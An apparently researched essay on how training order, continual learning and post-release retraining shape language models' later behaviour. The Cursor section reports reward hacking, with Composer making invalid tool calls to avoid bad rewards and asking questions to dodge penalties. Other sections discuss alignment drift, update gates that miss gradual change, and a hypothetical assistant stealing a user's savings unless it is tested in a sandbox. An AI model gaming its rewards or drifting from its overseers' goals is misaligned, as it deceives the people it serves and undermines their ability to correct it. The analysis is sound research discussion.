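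The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. In a check on one run of preference training, the two copies' weights moved by almost the same amount, so a smaller change to the weights does not explain why the safety copy kept more of its refusals. A second model, Pythia-1B, showed a larger gap, with a loss of 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy, although its two copies were less evenly matched at the start.

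To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the safety text and the filtered web pages, in opposite orders. Average erosion was 20.9 points with the safety text last and 35.9 with it first. Because the data were the same, the 15-point gap comes from order alone. The most likely explanation is that the later web pages undid most of the safety text's effect, since the copy trained on the safety text first behaved much like copies never trained on it.

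The effect also depends on how much training came before. On a slightly different set of prompts, the safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion. It was 3.0 points after 504 billion, which is within the variation between runs, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Shrinking the window to 5 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint removed nearly all of the effect. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a window of 500 million would probably do little to them. But 500 million is about 1% of 49 billion, and the same share of 4 trillion would be 40 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues did not test a window that large.

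It is less clear what in the safety text was responsible. The writing about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model was probably not just copying phrases. But the copy trained on synthetic educational text had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's, which is hard to explain if the subject matter is what counts. The final window preserved a habit of refusing but not the judgement of when to refuse. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests than the web copy, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful their outputs were.

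### What matching scores leave out

The case for a hidden difference depends on how well the copies matched before preference training. They were close on refusals, following instructions and general ability. Their similar scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, are weak evidence of a match, because they were about 25%, which is what guessing would give. No copy's refusal rate differed significantly from the safety copy's when compared one at a time, but a joint test of all six copies gives F = 3.3, where F compares the variation between copies with the variation between runs. With three runs of each copy, that is just past the usual 5% threshold, so the copies were similar but probably not the same. This difference doesn't explain the main result, because the safety copy began with fewer refusals than the web copy.

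A model's state includes how it will respond to more training, and a handful of test scores describes that state very incompletely. A developer who looks only at scores is in a similar position to Ashby's visitor, who couldn't see what the accident had changed inside the dog.

*No Second Run* (2026) provides related evidence from a larger model, with 30 billion weights. The model's developers ranked its checkpoints before and after giving each the same light fine-tuning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 among 13 checkpoints from the first phase of training and 0.44 among 10 later ones. One checkpoint rose from sixth place to first. The scores before fine-tuning had levelled off while the scores after it kept rising, so a developer who looked only at the scores before fine-tuning might have stopped training too early. Some of the reshuffling must be chance, since the later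 checkpoints' original scores were all within 1.3 points of each other and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. The two rankings also used different tests.

The starting weights also influence which things a model learns. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared separately post-trained versions of the same base model and found that they tended to improve on the same problems. The median correlation between the gains of versions from different families was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. An existing version predicted a new version's results better than a larger model's success rate did, which suggests that the overlap is not only due to some problems being easier for any model to learn.

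### Recovering the order from a finished model

In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) looked for a trace of training order in the weights by examining its effect on the model's output vocabulary, the set of tokens it can produce. Sweeney calculated how the difference H_B g_A − H_A g_B would shift the model's score for each token, and how much each shift contributes to the gap in loss between the two orders.

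In three models, at most about 1.5% of the tokens in the vocabulary accounted for 80% of the effect of training order. Random changes to the weights can also concentrate the effect in a few tokens, so which tokens are most affected is better evidence. When Sweeney trained the models in both orders and measured the difference, 82% to 99% of the predicted top 20 tokens appeared in the measured top 20, compared with 35% to 49% for random changes of the same size. The top tokens often make sense. For a model trained on code and legal text, nine of the top 20 were single digits, perhaps because programs and statutes use numbers differently.

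Reducing the influence of ten of these tokens during training closed a median of 32% of the gap between the two orders in Qwen-3-4B. Doing the same with equally common tokens whose scores were near zero closed almost none of it.

Sweeney could also tell which order each of two models had trained in, and was right in 66 of 72 cases, where guessing would get half right. This required both models, the original weights and the two candidate datasets. With only one of the two trained models, the method did no better than chance on three of the four models tested. The trace also faded with further training. When both versions of Qwen-3-4B trained on a third kind of text, a median of 27% of the original difference remained after four updates and 7% after sixteen. These experiments mostly used a single step on each dataset, which leaves a much smaller trace than a full stage of training would.

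Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found a longer-lasting trace of training order after longer training. They taught Llama-3.2-1B facts about famous people under made-up names, one group of names at a time, for six groups. They asked the model about each name and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six groups fell along a line in the order of training. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, could tell names in the first group from names in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, including names left out of the classifier's training. When the model was instead trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, the classifier did no better than chance.

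The trace mostly reflects how recently the model last trained on a group, since repeating an earlier group moved it to the recent end of the line. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier was still right about 63% of the time after 30 further passes through all six groups shuffled together, when the model had seen every group equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the distinction persists because it doesn't interfere with training. They also found that neither the size of the activations nor the model's confidence accounted for most of the effect.

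A classifier can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the classifier detects. With extra training, the model could report which of two stages a name came from, with 79.8% accuracy on names left out of that training. Nobody has shown that the trace affects what the model does without such training, so the trace alone is evidence of a change in the model's state but not in its behaviour.

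### Early differences that training erases

Training can also remove the effects of a model's starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every starting size led to at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. With the optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon, accuracy on new images varied by only 4 to 5 percentage points. With a well-tuned version of gradient descent, it was 94.2% for every starting size.

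More training alone did not help, as the range was about the same after 5,000 passes through the data at the low learning rate as after 300. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and only has to make their product equal 1. Plain gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. A model that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, while one that starts at a = 2 and b = 0 ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Both solve the problem, so training no longer changes them, but their final weights still depend on where they started. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, makes a² − b² shrink toward zero. Larger steps, smaller batches and methods like Adam also help erase the effect of the starting point.

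Das and colleagues studied only small image classifiers and only the size of the starting weights, so their findings don't contradict the results about final windows in language models. They show that training doesn't preserve every early difference, and that the training method affects which differences remain. But their main measure is accuracy, and models with equal accuracy can still differ in other ways, as Lu and colleagues' copies did.

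*The Butterfly Effect* is about much smaller disturbances. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach separate solutions, meaning the loss rises somewhere on the straight line between their final weights. The two solutions performed about equally well, but the copies' internal activations also differed in ways that rearranging their neurons would not explain.

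This sensitivity drops quickly. By 0.5% of the way through training, the same disturbances had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large ones mattered. Pretrained models are generally far more stable than random ones, but longer pretraining doesn't always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on five language tasks, and on two of them the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most easily diverted. They saw a similar trend when fine-tuning OLMo on maths problems.

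Adam made the classifiers more sensitive to tiny disturbances, but Das and colleagues found that it largely erased the effect of the starting size. Both can be true because a training method can bring models to similar accuracy with very different weights. The findings on timing also conflict less than they seem to. A tiny, arbitrary change matters most at the start of training, when it can determine which of many comparable solutions the model reaches. Half a billion tokens of safety text push the weights in a consistent direction, and their effect is strongest when little later training pushes the weights elsewhere.

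### Whose history the weights hold

Every agent built on Lu and colleagues' safety copy would share its resistance to losing refusals. The researchers chose the training text and its order, as developers do for commercial models. This training history isn't specific to any one agent unless a developer later trains the weights on that agent's own experience.

A developer can undo the effect of training order by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Lu and colleagues' experiment depended on this, since they started every copy from the same 49-billion-token checkpoint. To continue the same training from a checkpoint, a developer needs the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the right place in the data. *No Second Run* reports that when its developers resumed training with the work divided differently among their processors, the software fed the model its examples in a different order,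 and they had to correct it. Small discrepancies of this kind may not matter much in practice. In *LayerCheck* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-7B that recovered from an interruption during fine-tuning scored within a point of an uninterrupted one on all seven tests. But similar scores do not show that the two models would respond alike to further training.

Removing one influence while keeping everything that came later is much harder. In the example with a single weight, the step on A moved the weight by +0.1, and the step on B then brought it to −0.12. Subtracting the step on A gives −0.22, but training only on B would have given −0.2. The results differ because the step on A also changed the step on B. In a real model, every later step depends on all the earlier ones, so the error can't be worked out from the unwanted step alone.

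Sweeney could partly correct for order by subtracting η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) from a model trained on A and then B. In preference training, this closed a median of 77% of the gap in loss between that model and one trained in the opposite order. The correction required the exact batches used in training, and it could only swap the order of the two datasets, not remove the effect of either one. Another method closed about 90% of the gap after ordinary fine-tuning, but it needed the model trained in the opposite order as a target.

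A developer can also use further training to override an unwanted influence. The web pages largely overrode the safety text when they came second, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues' classifier shows that a trace can survive a lot of further training. The only sure method is to go back to a checkpoint from before the unwanted data and repeat all the training that came after it. For a large model, that can mean repeating most of a pretraining run, which the developer may not be able to afford. *No Second Run* puts a pretraining run at hundreds of thousands of processor-hours over several months.

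## Models whose weights change after release

Developers can keep training a model after they release it, so its weights also carry traces of what happened in use. Few deployed agents work this way in late 2026. The clearest commercial case is Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which has retrained models several times a day on how users react to them. Those models learn from all users together, and all users share the updated versions. Researchers have also built models that help rewrite their own weights, but have tested them on passages, puzzles and exam questions, not on the record of an agent's own work.

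### A model that writes its own training material

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, trains a model to write material for its own further training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call this material a self-edit. Their main experiment taught facts to Qwen2.5-7B:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
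3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. They do this with five lists for each passage and note which list produced the best copy.
5. They train the original model to write lists like the best ones, then start again with new passages.

Step 2 trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the existing weights without changing them. After two rounds of 50 passages each, the researchers tested the model on 200 new passages, either one at a time or all together.

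| Training material | Correct, one passage (%) | Correct, 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's lists, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's lists, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so how the model restates the information matters a lot. Only part of the overall gain comes from practice at writing lists. With 200 passages, the model's lists raised accuracy to 41.0% before any practice, and practice added 2.8 points. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven of 974 questions, which could be chance.

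Zweiger and colleagues also let a model with a billion weights choose how to train itself on the examples in grid puzzles. After practising these choices, the model solved the puzzles in 29 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 before practice and none when its weights stayed fixed. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that a well-chosen training setup could solve.

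A self-edit that helps one version of a model may not help a later one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore include the weights in the state of their learning problem and always score self-edits on the current model.

SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage, and an agent's daily work rarely supplies them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions, and that an agent could write a self-edit after each interaction, but they tested neither idea. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and training settings, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold.

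### Why new learning damages old

In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses old abilities when it learns something new. The same weights support many abilities, and each training step on new data adjusts them to lower the loss on that data. Because that loss doesn't measure the old abilities, training can weaken them without correcting the damage.

The single-weight example from the discussion of training order shows the effect. Dataset A's loss, ½(θ − 1)², is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 0, and dataset B's is lowest at θ = −1. If a developer trains a model that has fully learned A on B until θ reaches −1, its loss on A rises to ½(−2)² = 2, four times the loss at θ = 0, before the model had learned anything. A model with billions of weights may have settings that suit both datasets, but training on B alone does not steer it towards them.

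Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for forgetting by updating a model on eight passages in turn and retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually. They had not trained the model to retain anything, so the result is a baseline rather than the method's limit. Known remedies for forgetting include mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks, and storing new knowledge in separate weights.

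### Google's sleep phase

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, take the last approach. They compare a released model to a person with anterograde amnesia, the condition Henry Molaison had, because nothing passes from the model's context into lasting memory. Their remedy is a "sleep" phase in which the model takes in no new material and turns recent information into weights. (Anthropic's dreaming, by contrast, edits notes and leaves the weights alone.)

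The method builds on Behrouz and Mirrokni's *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different rates. Some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. An update to a fast block can overwrite what the block held, so sleep first transfers that content to a slower block:

1. The software works out the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
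2. It adds a small group of new weights, called an expert, to the slower block and freezes the rest of the model.
3. It trains the new expert until the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update. The old version acts as the teacher, and the training uses text that the two versions write.
4. It applies the update and clears any temporary experts from the fast block, which frees them for new material.

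If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, ten such transfers happen before the slower block's own update. Adding weights for each transfer reduces the risk that one will overwrite another.

A second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues also call dreaming, extends SEAL's loop. The model writes practice material with randomly chosen experts switched on to encourage unusual combinations. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each selected piece and rewards the model for each piece that improved the copy trained on it.

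| Test | Before (%) | Best rival method (%) | Sleep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 73.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 68.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025, competition maths | 42.4 | 45.1 | 46.1 |
| Facts from one passage | 31.9 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Grid puzzles | 0 | 72.5 | 80.0 |

The leads over rival methods are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the largest lead in maths, 2.6 points, is less than one problem, although each score averages 16 attempts. The lead over SEAL on grid puzzles is three attempts out of 40. Without dreaming, the scores on facts were only 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the gain there came from the stage that Behrouz and colleagues adapted from SEAL.

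Translation is a better test of lasting memory. The models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages new to them, into English. A model that relied on its context lost most of its gains when it learned one language after the other. A version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this version's loss as close to zero, but the test covered only two languages in sequence. Behrouz and colleagues also report near-perfect scores on finding facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens, but the model had to be fine-tuned on the test's training material, and scores dropped substantially without this step.

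All the models tested had 8 billion weights or fewer, and none of the tests resembles months of use with thousands of sleep phases. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method as research and said that deployed models "remain largely static". In mid-November, Forrester's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It* (2026) still discussed what would follow "if it ships".

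### Cursor's retraining on its users

Cursor has already put repeated retraining into products. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor records whether users accept or reject each suggestion and trains the model on the result. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

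0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model improved by leaving out unwanted ones.

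Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, the model behind its programming agent, and announced this in March 2026, according to the data science teaching site Daily Dose of DS. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

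Composer also learned behaviours that Cursor did not want. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor dealt with both problems by changing the rewards and continuing to train.

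Experience in use changed these deployed models' weights, and through them their later behaviour. It is less certain that Composer's cycle still runs. By November 2026, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok.

### Individual and pooled histories

An agent has an individual history if its past affects its own later behaviour but not that of other agents, as when it keeps a private memory folder. A pooled history belongs to a model that many agents share, and Cursor's models get one from their users. If a programmer in Lagos rejects a suggestion, the next version of the model may behave slightly differently for a programmer in Oslo.

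Each user contributes very little to a pooled history. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours, so a user who makes 1,000 of them supplies about one 33,000th of the data for an update. If Cursor removed that user's data and repeated the update, the new model would probably behave almost identically, even towards that user. Pooled learning is therefore only a partial answer to the argument that an agent's past does not shape it, because the weights have changed through experience in use but hardly any of that experience was the particular agent's own.

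Pooling feedback from many users also makes the learning possible. Jackson and colleagues say that user feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, so one person's reactions would usually be too few. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but each version would still pool the experience of everyone in that organisation.

Giving each agent its own changing weights also makes testing and serving harder. Every update risks making the model forget something and needs testing, so a developer with a million separate models would have to test each one. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that OpenAI was almost certainly not fine-tuning a model for each user, because that user's requests could then no longer go to whichever machine was idle. This objection is weaker for small adapters, which are easier to move between machines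 than whole models. Another commenter observed that ChatGPT either knew a detail from an earlier session or didn't, with no partial recall, which suggests that it was retrieving text. Notes avoid most of these problems, since the scaffold can give each user a separate folder and send every request to the same model.

### Getting the earlier weights back

SEAL's updates are easy to reverse while its adapters remain separate from the original weights, because removing the adapters restores the original model exactly. A developer can also undo just the latest update by removing its adapter. Removing an earlier adapter may not fully undo its effects, because the later ones were trained with it in place.

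Behrouz and colleagues do not discuss rollback. Their method freezes old weights while it trains a new expert, but deleting that expert would not undo the sleep, because by the end the fast block has also changed and its temporary experts are gone. To undo it, a developer would need a full checkpoint from before the sleep. Making one should be simple, since the old version has to exist during the transfer to act as the teacher.

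Each version of Composer is a checkpoint, and Cursor must keep at least two available to compare them on live users. It can therefore return to an earlier version for as long as it stores one, though Jackson and colleagues do not say how long that is. Cursor decides whether to go back. Doing so would remove what the model had since learned from every user, but not the code that the later version had written into their projects.

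### Herd's argument about alignment

A system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers or users want. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that a system could pass every alignment test at release and still lose its alignment by learning. He expects developers to build agents that learn on the job, because a worker who can't remember anything new is hard to employ. Some of what an agent learns will change how it applies its goals, even if the goals themselves stay the same. For example, an agent meant to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems are people and store that conclusion. It would then aim to be helpful and honest towards those systems too. Herd thinks developers will struggle to block such lessons without also blocking useful ones, such as where to file a report.

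He adds, however, that most learning will only make an agent better at what it already does, and that reflection could improve its values as well as damage them. He leaves open whether the outcome depends heavily on the path or is predictable from the starting point. His evidence is mainly anecdotes, such as chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He calls this evidence noisy and had not investigated it closely.

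The argument also applies to models with fixed weights, since a stored note can hold a new belief. When Herd wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Agents that choose what to write in their notes are now in use, so his prediction about what developers would build has partly come true.

The strongest reply is that developers do not have to accept everything a model learns. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL that checks each update before merging it into the weights. One version of the gate measures how much accuracy the model would lose on questions from earlier updates. If the loss is above 7 percentage points, the gate scales the update down to the largest fraction it finds within the limit, or rejects the update if that fraction is very small. A developer could use the same design to check whether an update makes a model less honest or more willing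 to help with harmful requests. Cursor applies the idea in practice by testing each new version before release, which is easier because one version serves everyone.

A gate protects only the properties it measures. Hoy and Celik also tried gates based on the model's confidence and on how far its output probabilities had moved. Over eight updates, all three gates allowed a similar total shift in output probabilities, but the cumulative gain in performance ranged from 0.154 to 0.397. The ranking of the gates is tentative because Hoy and Celik report the better of two evaluations for each, but it suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The copies that Lu and colleagues trained had similar refusal rates until further training made those rates diverge, so a gate that measured only refusals could have passed them all.

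Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits supports both sides. Learning during use changed the model's behaviour in a way nobody intended, and Cursor noticed and corrected it. But Jackson and colleagues say they caught it through monitoring, which suggests that the tests before release had missed it. A sharp fall in the number of edits is also easy to see, while a gradual change in what an agent counts as a person would not show up in the edit count. The case is weak evidence for Herd's mechanism, because the habit came from a flaw in the rewards, not from a conclusion the agent had reached and remembered.

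Gradual change can also pass a series of tests if each version is compared only with the one before. Eight updates that each lower accuracy by 6 points would all pass a test that allows a 7-point drop, but together they could lower it by 48 points. Comparing every version with the original release would reveal the loss, provided the developer has kept that release and tests the ability that has declined. Such checks suit weights that change every few hours better than notes that an agent may rewrite many times in one session.

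## Simulated populations that can or cannot undo a loss

Someone with a saved copy could restore almost every system described so far, so none of those systems shows what a permanent loss would add. In *Time Without Death*, Canhui Liu (2026) studied this in populations of simple simulated learners, where the experimenter decides whether a dead agent's skill survives. Newcomers could learn nearly everything the population knew from its records when skills disappeared at death, but nothing from them when successors received copies of the skills. In other experiments, agents that couldn't take back a commitment earned trust, and agents that couldn't avoid their own death provided for their successors. However, Liu's design determined much of this in advance. When agents could choose whether to keep costly records, losing their skills at death hardly made them more likely to do so.

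### Two distinctions and a newcomer

Liu sees human society as a way of coping with death. People take much of their know-how with them when they die, and children are born knowing almost nothing, so societies pass knowledge on through teaching, inheritance and tradition. Groups of AI agents can already agree on conventions and cooperate, but Liu argues that they do this without facing the problem that human institutions solve, which is the loss of knowledge when members die.

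One objection is that programmers have simulated death for decades, for example in genetic algorithms that delete poor performers and breed from good ones. Liu replies that an outsider can cancel these deaths by restoring a checkpoint or copying the agent elsewhere, and calls such an end heteronomous. Human finitude is constitutive in Liu's terms because nobody can cancel a human death. The test is whether an outsider could reset the agent, regardless of what, if anything, the agent experiences.

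Liu also distinguishes knowing about finitude from being motivated by it. A child learns about death at a grandparent's funeral, and the lesson affects her because she will die too. An agent could learn from many such examples to leave records or use the language of mourning. Liu predicts that this knowledge will not motivate an agent that can escape its own end.

Liu draws on Heidegger and Williams for the importance of irreversibility, and on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt for the treatment of newcomers. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt uses "natality" for the fact that people enter the world by birth, as strangers who can begin something new. Liu thinks the newcomer's ignorance makes a real beginning possible. Liu calls machine succession "anti-natal" because a new AI model builds on what its predecessor accumulated.

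Arendt bases her claim on the newcomer's ability to act, not on ignorance. She says that a birth can make a new beginning felt only because the newcomer can act, meaning take the initiative. Totschnig (2017), in *Arendt’s Notion of Natality*, compares her scattered remarks and concludes that natality is the arrival of newcomers in a web of human relationships. A child has to find a place in that web, and the people around her have to respond. This keeps everyone able to begin things. Without newcomers, society would eventually settle into a fixed form.

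Totschnig's reading supports Liu's worry about populations that never gain new members. But a newcomer who already knew a great deal would also disturb existing relationships, so inherited knowledge alone would not make succession anti-natal. (Arendt reserves action for human beings, so she would not have counted a machine as a newcomer in any case.)

### Skills that agents copy and skills that die with them

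In the main simulation, an agent's skill is a string of 0s and 1s, and its score is the share of digits that match a hidden target. A random string scores 0.50 on average. Agents improve their strings by limited trial and error, then die, and newcomers replace them. Newcomers can read a shared record of limited capacity.

Liu compared three arrangements. In the first, a successor receives a copy of the dying agent's skill, and no agent writes in the shared record. In the second, the skill disappears, but what the agent wrote in the record remains. In the third, each successor starts from nothing. The third population stopped improving, while the other two kept improving over the generations. Liu then gave a new group of agents only the shared record and measured how well they did.

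| What happens at death | Who writes in the record | Score of individual agents | Score of newcomers given only the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor gets a copy of the skill | Nobody | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| The skill disappears | The agents, before they die | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Liu describes the first population as able but "culturally empty". The gap between the newcomers' scores is 0.43, about 42 times the typical variation between runs (a Cohen's d of about 42). Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The figure here is so high mainly because runs of the program differ so little, typically by about 0.01 (0.43 divided by 42).

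The copied population was bound to score 0.50, because its agents had no reason to write anything and newcomers with an empty record can only guess. Liu acknowledges that the simulation builds in this difference in record-keeping and does not let it evolve. The two populations therefore differ both in whether skills survive death and in whether agents write them down. The simulation does not include a population whose skills survive death and whose agents also write them down. Newcomers to that population would presumably do about as well as those in the second row, because they would have the same kind of record to read.

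Liu varied how much the mortal agents wrote down and found that an intermediate amount worked best, but reports no such test of the copied population. The claim that transmissible culture arises "only under irreversible loss" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Comparing the second and third arrangements supports the narrower claim that when skills disappear at death, a population needs some kind of record to keep improving.

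The assumption that copied agents have no reason to write things down also fits current language model agents poorly. Developers can copy a model as often as they like, but they still give agents memory folders because copying fixed weights doesn't pass on what an agent learned in a session.

The task is also a poor model of human knowledge. Liu starts from know-how that people can't fully put into words, but an agent could write down a string of digits exactly if the record had room. The target never changes, so a newcomer succeeds by reproducing what earlier agents found. The simulation can measure how well a population preserves its knowledge, but not whether newcomers begin anything new in Arendt's sense.

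### Handing over to a successor with a language model

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, 2026), by a different Liu, tested a similar loss with real language models. It used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent must work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of its lives without help and in 95.8% when it had a note of at most 300 characters stating the rules, so a short note could hold everything an agent needed.

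Six models each played the worlds in two ways. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain, which by the end had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives.

Yibo Liu then separated the effect of replacing the agent from the effect of shortening the record. When each new agent received the full record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent, so replacement alone did not reduce performance. In the worlds with the largest shortfall, the chain recovered between 70% and 82% of it when agents still received only 300 characters but the writer of each note could consult the full record. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. A rule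 that takes several lives to notice is unlikely to survive if each writer has seen only one life and a short note.

In Canhui Liu's simulation, the mortal agents scored almost as well as the copied ones. Here, agents that lost their history did much worse unless they had a full record. The single agent, which faced no such loss, produced a history that a successor could have used just as well. A scaffold can keep such a transcript automatically, so a language model agent doesn't need to be mortal to leave a record that newcomers can learn from.

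### Whether loss makes agents keep records

Canhui Liu tested directly whether loss favours record-keeping by making the tendency to write records an inherited trait that carried a penalty. Agents with higher scores left more offspring, so if loss favoured the trait, it should have spread when skills disappeared at death. Averaged over the difficulty settings, the trait was not significantly more common in that population than in the one where skills were copied. Loss favoured the trait at one difficulty setting, with a Cohen's d of about 0.8, but not at a neighbouring one.

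Liu attributes this to newcomers being able to relearn the skill within their own lifetimes, so a record has little lasting value. The writer also bears the burden immediately, while others get the benefit. If every newcomer can read the record, the offspring of an agent that never writes can still use what its rivals wrote. Liu therefore retreats to the narrower claim that loss makes records necessary for skills to last but does not make agents evolve the habit of keeping them.

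Passing on knowledge is easier when the older generation doesn't have to write or teach. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), earlier agents only had to do the task while new reinforcement learners watched. The new learners had less and less opportunity to watch as they gained experience. Over several generations, they outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This worked even when each generation started with random weights, which gives some support to Liu's view that starting again can be useful.

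*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a richer version in which language model agents gathered energy, reproduced and died on a grid. They also wrote texts that outlasted them, and later agents built on these in branching lines. The paper attributes the texts to scarce resources and limited lifespans together, so it does not show how much death contributes.

### A comparison with human family trees

Liu also compared the simulated populations with records of Chinese elites, European nobles, and mathematicians and their doctoral students. In the copied population, the correlation between a parent's status and its child's was about 1.0. The human figures were 0.55 for Tang-dynasty China, 0.39 for the nobles, 0.08 for Qing-dynasty China, where examinations counted for more, and 0.05 for the mathematicians. The simulated correlation fell into this range only when nearly all deaths destroyed the skill.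 Copying also left the agents in many separate family lines, like the Chinese and European families. A shared record instead linked about 97% of the agents, close to the 91% for mathematicians.

Liu calls these matches consistent with the argument but not proof of it. Even that gives the simulated results too much weight, because a copy naturally has nearly the same score as its parent, and the program counted all newcomers who learned from the record as one lineage. The records for mathematicians are also more complete than those for families, which makes mathematicians look better connected.

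### Promises that one side can take back

Liu tested irreversibility in dealings between agents with a trust game in which one player must invest before the other decides whether to keep a promise. Suppose Ann can give Bob $10, which he can turn into $30, and he promises to return $15. If the promise binds him, Ann gains $5 and Bob gains $15. If he can cancel it after she pays, he does best by keeping the $30, so Ann keeps her $10 and neither gains.

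Liu's agents were small reinforcement learners that learned by trial and error, keeping a table of how well each action had worked in each situation. When commitments were final, the investment rate was about 0.95 and agents honoured nearly all their promises. When agents could roll a commitment back, the rate fell to about 0.05. Liu concludes that "Reversible agents cannot promise", and that human trust does not constrain a system that someone can run again.

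The experiment supports the first conclusion when the agent that made the promise can undo it. It doesn't cover cases where an operator restores an agent's memory after a deal, because that reset doesn't undo the payment or the signed contract. An agent can also make a credible promise by leaving a deposit with a third party, as people do, as long as nobody can roll back the deposit.

Being able to run an agent more than once can create trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings. An AI assistant could earn a $50,000 profit and split it with her, or steal the whole $150,000. Without a way to check, Alice expects theft and refuses. She might then trust it if she could pay $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and find out what it will do, as long as it can't react to the test.

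There is now an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its behaviour, when Bobble chooses theft 7% of the time and Alice runs the test five times in six. If Alice trusts the assistant without a test, she expects $16,250 (0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000). If she tests it first, she expects the same amount (0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000). Bobble makes $25,000 from honesty and the same on average from theft, which succeeds only when Alice skips the test. Both do better than if Alice had refused.

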